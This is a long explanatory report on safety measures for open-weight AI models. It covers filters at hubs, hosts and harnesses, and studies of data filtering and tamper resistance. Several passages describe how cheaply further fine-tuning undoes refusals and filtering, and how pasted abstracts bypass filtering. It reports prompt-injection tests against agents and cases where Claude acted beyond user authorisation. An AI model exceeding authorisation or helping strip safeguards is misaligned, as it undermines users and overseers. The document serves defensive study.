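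Taboga's comparison of share prices addresses the question more directly. The Nasdaq 100 index fell by about 3% around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and again around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. After R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0%, apparently because investors thought AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. After Kimi K3, Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and the biggest losers were two Chinese laboratories that also release open models, Zhipu AI (down 35.1%) and MiniMax (down 17.1%). On cryptocurrency exchanges, contracts that track the value of OpenAI fell by 5.0% and those that track Anthropic fell by 1.8%.

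These falls suggest that investors expected Kimi K3 to take customers mainly from other open models. This evidence is imperfect because company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran also affected markets in the same days, and the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts may be thinly traded.

Within days of the launch, Moonshot had so many customers that it ran short of computing capacity and paused new subscriptions. When the developer of an open-weight model has to turn customers away, other hosts can serve them, whereas a closed developer would have to find more chips to serve them itself.

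## Where safety measures can be applied once weights are public

Moonshot's filters no longer apply when a customer moves from Moonshot's own service to another host. Whether anything replaces them depends on the new host, the software around the model and the organisation that uses it. The developer can also take measures earlier, while training the model and deciding whether to publish it. This table lists the intervention points, meaning the stages or parties at which a safety measure can be applied.

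| Intervention point | Who acts | What a measure covers | How use falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and training | The original developer | Every copy, including private ones | Someone retrains the model, supplies what it lacks or uses another model |
| Testing and release | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The whole model, until release | The developer publishes the weights, or a rival publishes similar ones |
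| Model hub | Hugging Face, ModelScope and others | New downloads from that hub | The user has a copy already or finds one elsewhere |
| Inference hosts and routers | The company that runs the model or passes on the request | All requests it carries | The user switches company or self-hosts |
| Harness and application | Whoever writes or configures the software | Actions taken through that software | The user changes the settings or the software |
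| Deploying organisation | The company or public body that puts the model to work | Its own staff, customers and systems | The user works outside any such organisation |
| Chips and cloud | Chipmakers and cloud companies | Rented machines, or chips with special controls | The user owns ordinary chips |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cover most of these points in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They are from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), which makes the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in showing that open release is manageable. They argue that publishing the weights shifts safety work to the earlier training stage and to hubs, hosts and users. They leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

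### Training data and training

Only the original developer can make choices that affect every copy of a model, such as what to leave out of the training data. If that data doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a user who removes the model's refusals still gets no useful instructions. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available, and one that does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

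Users can get around data filtering by pasting a paper with the missing knowledge into the prompt, connecting the model to a search tool or training it on the material themselves. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Few customers will need the model to know about papers on pathogens, but finding a security flaw takes the same programming knowledge whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which abilities.

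Every copy of an open-weight model includes its trained refusals, but a few steps of further training can often remove them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. They advise developers to consider what a model could do without its safeguards before deciding how large a model to train.

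Developers can also publish an optional filter model alongside the weights. The filter blocks prompts that look malicious and checks each answer before the user sees it. Anyone running the model can leave the filter out, so it won't stop a determined attacker. Tse and colleagues still think it is worthwhile because it prevents some accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives other companies something to build on.

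A filter like this can check fewer requests than its reach suggests. In the earlier example of an imaginary model with 1,000 requests, the developer handles 300, other hosts 500 and self-hosters 200. The filter's reach is 80%, because the developer and the hosts could all run it. If the developer runs it but the only hosts that do so handle 200 of the 500 hosted requests, it checks 50%.

None of these measures can be applied to weights that people already have. Training data, for example, has to be filtered before the model is trained.

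### Testing and the decision to release

If a developer misjudges a model and releases its weights, it can't correct the mistake afterward as it could with a closed model. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models.

Safety testers ordinarily ask the finished model questions and check its answers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that this reveals little about an open-weight model, because people will use derived versions that nobody tested. A good result for the original doesn't show that the model will be safe after someone has fine-tuned it, compressed it or connected it to tools.

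Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own model before release, for example by fine-tuning it for biological or cyber misuse and measuring how capable it becomes. This gives a better idea of the most dangerous capabilities others could draw out of it. The result still depends on the testers' skill and budget and on the techniques known at the time, while attackers can keep trying for as long as copies exist.

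The developer then has to decide how much danger is too much. Tse and colleagues recommend looking at marginal risk, which is what a release adds to the harm people can already do with existing models and tools. If a closed model or an older open one offers the same help cheaply, publication adds little. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases could each pass by adding a little danger, even if one release that added the same total would have failed. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. They leave the final decision to overall judgement and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

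A developer can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until the weights were public, Z.AI could still have patched or withdrawn the model, and the early stages may have given defenders time to repair flaws that the model could find. This account comes from Z.AI itself, and an independent report on the security partners' findings would be more informative.

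Özcan and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be. They say the main obstacle is that developers share no standard for release, so one company can release, after minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. They note that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models of the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

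Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the conditions for access. These bodies would sort models into three tiers by ability, autonomy, the stakes of the field, purpose and safety record. A high result on any one of these would put a model in a higher tier. Small teaching models would be open to everyone, and the most capable models would not be available for download. This system could stop one careless developer from undermining the precautions of others in the same country, but it would not bind developers in countries without such a body.

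### Model hubs

A hub such as Hugging Face controls the most convenient way to get a model. It can take the model down, check people's identity before they download it, or add a warning. It can also switch off the demo on the model's page, so that only people able to run the model themselves can try it. Hugging Face considered switching off the demo in 2022 for GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive forum.

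These measures matter because most people don't have to remove a safeguard themselves. If a skilled team removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. A hub that takes down that version keeps it from people who wouldn't look for it elsewhere, but not from the team that made it.

Hugging Face's content policy gives it broad powers to act. The company promises immediate action against content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to computer systems or that attempts to generate malicious code, according to clauses quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page that tracks the policy. It can also moderate other content as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas adds that uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse, and that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts.

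Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes consent as the policy's central value. Consent is a useful test for a model made to imitate a particular actress, but it is less useful for a general coding model that can also write attack code, because nobody designed the model for that purpose and no identifiable person's consent is missing.

Hugging Face hasn't enforced its rules consistently, even where they clearly apply. It bans sexual content made without explicit consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models designed to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, with filenames that make this clear. The research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the hub, and seven produced fake nude images even though the testers didn't try to bypass safeguards. That result appears in the OECD's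 *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), a database entry with a machine-written summary.

Copies also move between hubs. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found models on Hugging Face that had come from Civitai, another model-sharing site. An archive of Civitai's models linked to the copies, so users who couldn't find a model on Civitai could get it from Hugging Face.

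These cases involve image models, so they don't show how Hugging Face would treat a language model that could help with a cyberattack. Still, if a hub leaves up files openly named for a forbidden purpose, it would probably struggle to catch a dangerous model with an innocuous name.

Better tools for tracing models might help. Researchers can infer which base model a version came from, and developers can put a watermark in the weights to identify modified copies. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort. They also report that use restrictions are often missing after someone modifies a model and uploads it again.

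### Inference hosts and routers

Hosts and routers receive requests as users make them, so they can use many of the same measures as closed developers, such as filtering prompts, verifying customers and watching accounts for suspicious patterns.

Competition limits what a host can achieve alone. If 39 of 40 hosts refuse a request, a determined attacker can still use the fortieth. The 39 refusals still prevent some careless misuse, because most customers will not look for a host without filters. But hosts that pay for filters risk losing traffic to cheaper rivals. A router could avoid this problem by filtering requests to all the hosts it uses, or by listing only hosts that meet its conditions.

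OpenRouter, the router with the best public records, reserves these powers in its *Terms of Service* (2026) but accepts no obligation to control what users send. It may screen, edit or block any input it finds objectionable, without notice. This includes automated screening for malware and known child sexual abuse material. It can also suspend customers who break the terms attached to a model, or when the model's provider asks it to.

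OpenRouter may also know little about its customers. They have to register, but the terms mention only contact information such as an email address, and customers can pay in cryptocurrency. OpenRouter tries to tell model providers which country a request came from, but warns that it can't always do so accurately.

OpenRouter generally doesn't keep prompts unless customers choose to have them logged, apart from temporary storage for some features. That protects privacy but makes it hard to review someone's past requests for a pattern of misuse. OpenRouter does use a model to sort prompts by topic for its public statistics, without storing them afterwards. A safety classifier could work in a similar way, but it would have to check every request instead of a small sample.

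Open-weight and closed models also differ in their terms on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* links to the Hugging Face licences for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, but for Claude it lists a contract with Anthropic, the seller. A customer who misuses Claude through Amazon therefore has a contract with the developer as well as an account with the host. If a customer misuses Qwen, Amazon is the only company in a practical position to intervene.

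### How size keeps some models on hosts' servers

Running a model normally requires enough fast memory to hold all its weights:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 GB

1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB = 17.5

That means at least 18 accelerators (AI chips) with 80 GB of memory each, plus memory for the text the model is processing. A model with 27 billion weights needs about 13.5 GB and fits on one consumer graphics card.

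Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will therefore go through a host, which could apply safety measures. Others could still run it themselves. Compressing the weights to 2 bits each would halve the memory needed to 700 GB, or nine accelerators, probably with some loss of quality. They could also rent all 18 accelerators, which would cost $45 an hour, or $1,080 a day, if each costs $2.50 an hour. That would put off most hobbyists but not a well-funded criminal group. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

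People who run smaller models give up some ability. In Mozilla's September 2026 figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below. Hosts can apply safety measures to most attempts at a dangerous task if it needs the strongest models, but may reach very few if a 27-billion-weight model is good enough. Small models are also improving, so abilities that now require a data centre may later be available on a home computer.

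### How adoption changes the reach of a filter

The reach of closed developers' filters can shrink without anyone changing a filter. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models had 11% of tokens in April 2026 and a record 62% on 22 August. The closed developers' own filters could cover only the rest:

April: 100% − 11% = at most 89%

22 August: 100% − 62% = at most 38%

Both results are upper limits, because Vercel's count leaves out open-weight models from some laboratories. Comparing a full month with a record day also makes the change look larger than comparing two full months would. In both periods, a filter at the gateway could have covered everything the gateway routed.

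Despite their smaller share, closed developers would have been checking more tokens in August than in April if total traffic had grown more than 2.3-fold (89 ÷ 38). Some of the open-weight traffic went to services run by developers such as DeepSeek, which could apply their own filters. The rest went to other hosts, and only those hosts or the gateway could have filtered it.

### Nvidia, Stripe and control of the routes

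Two companies agreed in 2026 to buy services through which people find and use open-weight models. On 19 August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. Neither company disclosed the price, and the reported figures collected in SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) range from over $7 billion to over $8 billion. Two weeks later, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to Fortune's *It's official* (2026).

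Stripe is acquiring OpenRouter, which it says connects businesses to more than 400 models from over 80 providers, so a single decision by Stripe could affect a lot of traffic. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls the router a "strategic control point", meaning a place where customers find, choose and pay for AI services. Stripe could also use that position to refuse dangerous requests, and its experience with payment fraud might help it identify customers who hide their identities. But Stripe has a commercial reason to keep requests flowing, and customers it turned away could go to another router.

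Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open-weight models, so it benefits when more people run them. It has also published over 500 models of its own on Hugging Face, according to the German broadcaster DW. As the hub's owner, it would be responsible for moderating its competitors' models as well as its own. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to increase Nvidia's control over AI software and development tools.

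Both sides of the Nvidia deal have promised neutrality. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says developers will not need Nvidia's chips to use Hugging Face (DBTA, *NVIDIA Acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 Billion*). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (HotHardware, *It's Official*). He now argues that the deal will spread power by giving closed services stronger competition (Fierce Network, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*).

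These promises cover chips, clouds and competition, but they don't commit Nvidia to checking models for danger. Neutrality could make such checks harder, because removing a rival's model might look like favouritism. Nvidia could reduce that suspicion by publishing its criteria and applying them to its own models. Neither buyer would control every route to models, since ModelScope and GitHub also distribute weights and Vercel runs a competing gateway.

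### The harness and the application

The model in an agent can act only through the software around it, called the harness. When a coding agent proposes to delete a folder, the harness can run the command, ask the user for approval or block it. The harness's developers can also limit which files the agent opens and which websites it visits, whether the model is open or closed.

Mozilla argues that this layer, the harness, matters more than the model. It says changing the harness can affect performance more than switching models, and that whoever controls it controls how AI behaves. It also warns that harnesses have few guardrails, because users approve agents' requests "by default up to 93% of the time".

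Mozilla's announcement gives no source for that number, but it matches one in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. According to that post, users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If this is the source, the figure is an overall acceptance rate, not a maximum, and covers a single product from a closed developer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most requests are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the longer plans Claude shows them, so they do examine some of what they are asked to approve. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused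 it, and the refusal rate was about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It allows low-risk actions such as reading files and sends the rest to a classifier, which makes a quick decision and then checks anything suspicious more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to get an action approved.

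The testers' own files were not at risk, and people protecting real work might pay more attention. Anthropic also has a product to promote. In its earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to suggest that repeatedly asking for permission is a weak safeguard.

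Another test in the same Anthropic article is relevant to whether the harness matters more than the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against instructions hidden in material such as web pages and meant to make an agent act against its user. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded how often the attack succeeded.

| Models | Without an automated check | With an automated check |
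|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The automated check cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures by more than two-thirds, but Anthropic's models, which had no check, still did much better. The harnesses also differed, and OpenAI has since updated its check, so this isn't a clean comparison of models. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that the harness matters more than the model, at least for this kind of attack. The published results cover only closed models, so they don't show how much a good harness would protect an open-weight one.

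Auto mode also depends on a closed model, since the classifier Anthropic described in the earlier article was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers of open harnesses could use an open-weight classifier instead, but users could remove it. Claude Code users can already switch the checks off, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

A bigger problem for Mozilla's argument is that harness checks like this one mainly protect the user. The argument is therefore much weaker for deliberate misuse than for accidents and hijacked agents, where it is persuasive. Auto mode blocks actions the user hasn't authorised, which helps a programmer whose agent goes beyond its task or has read planted instructions. It does much less to protect other people from a programmer who intends harm, because someone who wants to attack a hospital can choose or write a harness that allows it.

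### The deploying organisation

A hospital or bank that uses a model can decide who has access to it, which records the model may read and which decisions need human approval. It can also keep logs and switch the model off. If it hosts the model itself, these measures can cover every request to that copy, but not requests that employees make to another copy on their own laptops.

Toh and Jain's five-level scale of autonomy offers one way to decide how much freedom to give a model:

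- **Level 0:** it only answers prompts.
- **Level 1:** it uses tools, with a person confirming.
- **Level 2:** it carries out plans with human checkpoints.
- **Level 3:** it works for long periods with authority to act.
- **Level 4:** it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed.

A bank might let a model summarise loan applications at level 0 but not approve loans at level 3. The weights would be the same, but at level 0 an employee could catch a mistake before it affected a customer.

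An organisation that hosts its own model also has to do work that a closed developer would otherwise do. It has to find out about corrected weights and install them, and it should test the model again after fine-tuning, because even harmless training data can weaken refusals, as Tse and colleagues warn. Some organisations will probably fall behind on this work, since many developers already find open models hard to maintain.

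Central settings can make a safety policy less dependent on individual employees. Companies that use Claude Code can set a default for everyone, as Garner Health did to give all 550 of its employees auto mode. An open harness could have the same feature. But an organisation has to choose to use such controls, and a fraud ring that self-hosts a model can leave them out.

### Chips and cloud companies

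Every copy of a model runs on chips, so a measure built into hardware could in principle reach self-hosted models too. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals in which developers would encrypt the weights and chips would run them only after authorised decryption. A developer could then refuse to authorise a user it had banned.

Nobody has demonstrated this with a model as large as today's best. It wouldn't affect weights that people already hold unencrypted, and anyone who managed to extract the decrypted weights could share them. It would also give the developer a say over every use of the model, which is much of what people hope to avoid by choosing open weights.

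Cloud companies can already check the identity of people who rent chips and close an account after a complaint, but detecting misuse on their own is harder. Eighteen accelerators running day and night could be serving a startup's customers or searching for flaws in a hospital's network, and the bill would look the same. Reading the prompts might reveal the difference, but it would also expose every honest customer's private data. Cloud companies are therefore best placed to act after someone else, such as the victim of an attack, has traced the misuse to an account. They can do nothing about a model with 27 billion weights running on a home computer.

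## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

Only the safeguards in a model's weights go with every copy, including one on a home computer. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or they can try to keep it from learning how to fulfil them.

Bengio and colleagues report that refusal training is much easier to undo once the weights are public. Researchers have therefore looked for more tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that take more effort to undo. They usually measure this effort by the amount of further training required, which they may express as steps (small adjustments to the weights), tokens of training text, or the cost of the chips.

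### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is harder to teach a model something it never learned than to restore knowledge that later training has suppressed. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, built several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material.

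They filtered the text in up to two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents had too few of these terms to need the second stage. For the rest, a small classifier separated hazardous material from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

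The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the later material. The weak filter did the same with the general text but used the classifier on the later material, where it removed 4.96% of documents. O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on the filtered data with models trained on the unfiltered data.

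| Model | Hazardous biology in the training text | Safeguard added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Kept | None |
| Strong filter | Removed using the word list | None |
| Weak filter | Removed using the word list, then the word list and classifier | None |
| Circuit breaking | Kept | Training that disrupts how the model processes hazardous text |
| Combined | Removed | Circuit breaking |

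They also tried a version of circuit breaking that trains the model against simulated attacks on its internal processing.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

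The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They scored below the baseline on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. They showed no overall loss in abilities unrelated to biology, including general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

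The researchers then trained the models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after initial training.

When the researchers instead trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. A clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own notes is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge by accident.

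To teach the models false information, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology documents to include errors, then mixed the altered documents into the later training text. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

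### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well information pasted into a prompt gets round filtering. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract but models with circuit breaking did not, which is a good reason to combine circuit breaking with filtering. However, no model withstood an attack that combined further training with the abstract in the prompt.

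How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds for someone who already has the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could look up the answer directly. That argument is persuasive for a fact stated in one abstract, but a real project would require finding many papers, judging which ones are reliable and combining their findings.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field online. If the same is true of models, a filtered model would be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, even when both have the same search tool. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

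### Why safeguards added later give way

Safety training applied to a finished model tends to change its behaviour superficially and leave its knowledge in place, so further training can undo the change. If a dangerous subject was filtered out of the model's original training data, there is much less knowledge to recover, and an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

Casper and colleagues describe a large gap between what developers of these later safeguards report and what other researchers find. The developers often say their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When others test these methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

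The same caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*, because the people who built its filters also chose and ran the attacks. They acknowledge that a better attack could succeed sooner, and they have published the models, so others can look for one. Bengio and colleagues say that filtering resists harmful fine-tuning about ten times better than defences applied later, but that figure appears to come from *Deep Ignorance* and so is not independent confirmation.

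The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall, though it recognised filtering as promising.

### The price of 10,000 steps

Ten times the resistance of a weak safeguard can still be cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two chips for their attacks, which Maiwald and colleagues take to be the total for four runs:

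17 hours × 2 chips ÷ 4 runs = 8.5 chip-hours per run

8.5 chip-hours × $5 ≈ $43

Maiwald and colleagues round this up to $50. The original wording could also mean 17 hours for each run, which would make the cost $170. Neither amount would stop someone otherwise ready to build a biological weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is not much of an obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 training steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think obtaining good training text would be harder. The fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But nobody knows how much text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

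Even safeguards that are hard to remove would protect an open-weight model only until one group removed them and published the retrained version. Tamper resistance is therefore most useful against people working alone, and against accidents. It may also delay the first unsafe version of a model, which would give hospitals and governments more time to prepare.

### Tests on other models in 2026

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The follow-up experiments of 2026 used even smaller models, with fewer than 6.9 billion weights, but they tested whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

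Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and people could misuse them to help design dangerous pathogens. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins.

Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions about other proteins. The effect grew with model size. As the models went from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

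The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. A developer who checked only the average effect could miss dangerous viruses on which the filter had little effect.

Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12–20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47–79. Smaller models cost less. The researchers already had the removed proteins, so the experiment didn't test whether attackers would struggle to find suitable material, as O'Brien and colleagues hope. Attackers probably wouldn't struggle to find proteins, because public databases hold the sequences.

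In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to reverse by also training against the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained the model on the rest. Every 50 steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents, the reverse of ordinary training.

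The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table also includes RMU, a method they applied to the filtered model after training.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
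| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training multiplied the required text by about three in the smallest model and by about 20 in the largest. RMU increased it much less at every size. Since both methods used the same amount of medical text, this difference supports the idea that the timing of a safeguard matters.

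The resistance is still low in absolute terms. The largest model read about 20 tokens for each of its weights, or roughly 20.6 billion in all, so an attacker would need only a tiny fraction of that amount:

2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%

The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* came to about 0.06% of the original training text. The two studies used different subjects and different measures of success, so their percentages aren't a fair comparison of the methods. In both, though, the attacker did far less training than the developer.

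Suppression also had the side effect of making the largest model somewhat worse at biology questions than the model with filtering alone, though its predictions of general text hardly changed. Suppression lost its advantage on medical questions over another method, which hides individual medical words from the model, when Glarou and Jaggi extended the medical training.

The token counts for filtering alone fall slightly as the models grow, which seems to contradict Maiwald and colleagues' finding that recovery gets more expensive. But each token takes more computing in a larger model. If computing rises in proportion to the number of weights, the cost of recovery rises about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest:

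(0.10 × 1,030) ÷ (0.13 × 113) ≈ 7

Both studies therefore suggest that filtering is harder to reverse in larger models. Neither shows whether the trend holds for models with trillions of weights. Larger models may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, which Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights during training so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one only to vetted researchers. That way, a vaccine laboratory would not lose a useful tool because of a filter meant for other people.

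### Why biology is easier to filter than code

Filtering works best when a dangerous task depends on specific facts found in a small share of documents. Some hazardous biology fits this description, because a model can't easily predict the result of a laboratory experiment that is missing from its training data. Even the crude word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth of the documents.

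Programming is different, because repairing a security flaw and exploiting it take the same knowledge. Bug reports, security patches and programming textbooks all contain it. Removing them from the training data would make the model worse at programming, while removing only hacking tutorials would leave most of the relevant knowledge in place, and a capable model might work out the rest. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence.

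Filtering is also less reliable for attitudes than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by other researchers, who removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being abusive, or agreeing to a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge. Training on text about bad behaviour may even help a model recognise and avoid it.

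Filtering biology out of training data isn't always easy either. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have had more success removing whole scientific fields than niche topics. But a broad filter removes more material that doctors and researchers need, while a narrow one may leave enough related text for the model to infer what was removed.

Before training its open-weight model GPT-OSS, OpenAI took the milder step of cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half, with no clear effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-OSS with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut, and found similar performance in biology. The comparison mainly tests the halving, although Casper and colleagues cite it as a case where filtering failed. If 50 documents contain the same fact, halving them still leaves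 about 25 to learn it from. The result is therefore compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, where the strong filter removed every flagged document.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

Safeguards in the weights may not survive an attack, so Tse and colleagues advise developers to attack their own models before release. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-OSS.

Before releasing the model in August 2025, its developers made versions designed to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they did not publish. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps $1 million or more, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

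The modified model performed worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that GPT-OSS did not reach the High level either.

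Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. They concluded that releasing GPT-OSS might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to attackers but would not greatly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much GPT-OSS added, because the researchers did not modify the rival models in the same way. However, OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release. The non-profit SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests, and its results were slightly less reassuring. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access.

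The budget OpenAI assumed is at least 20,000 times the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimate for reversing *Deep Ignorance*. A $50 test can show that a safeguard is cheap to defeat, but if the safeguard holds, a wealthier attacker may still defeat it. OpenAI's larger budget makes its negative result more informative, though the result covers only the methods its researchers tried in 2025.

Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release. They list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which help explain why:

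- Researchers have no standard test. They measure attacks in steps, tokens, computing or effort, so their results are hard to compare.
- Most studies examine only fine-tuning, although merging or compressing models can also weaken safeguards. Trying every kind of change would cost too much.
- Developers may choose superficial safeguards that do well on a known test but fail against a slightly different attack.
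- Nobody has a practical way to run these tests on the thousands of modified models that people publish.

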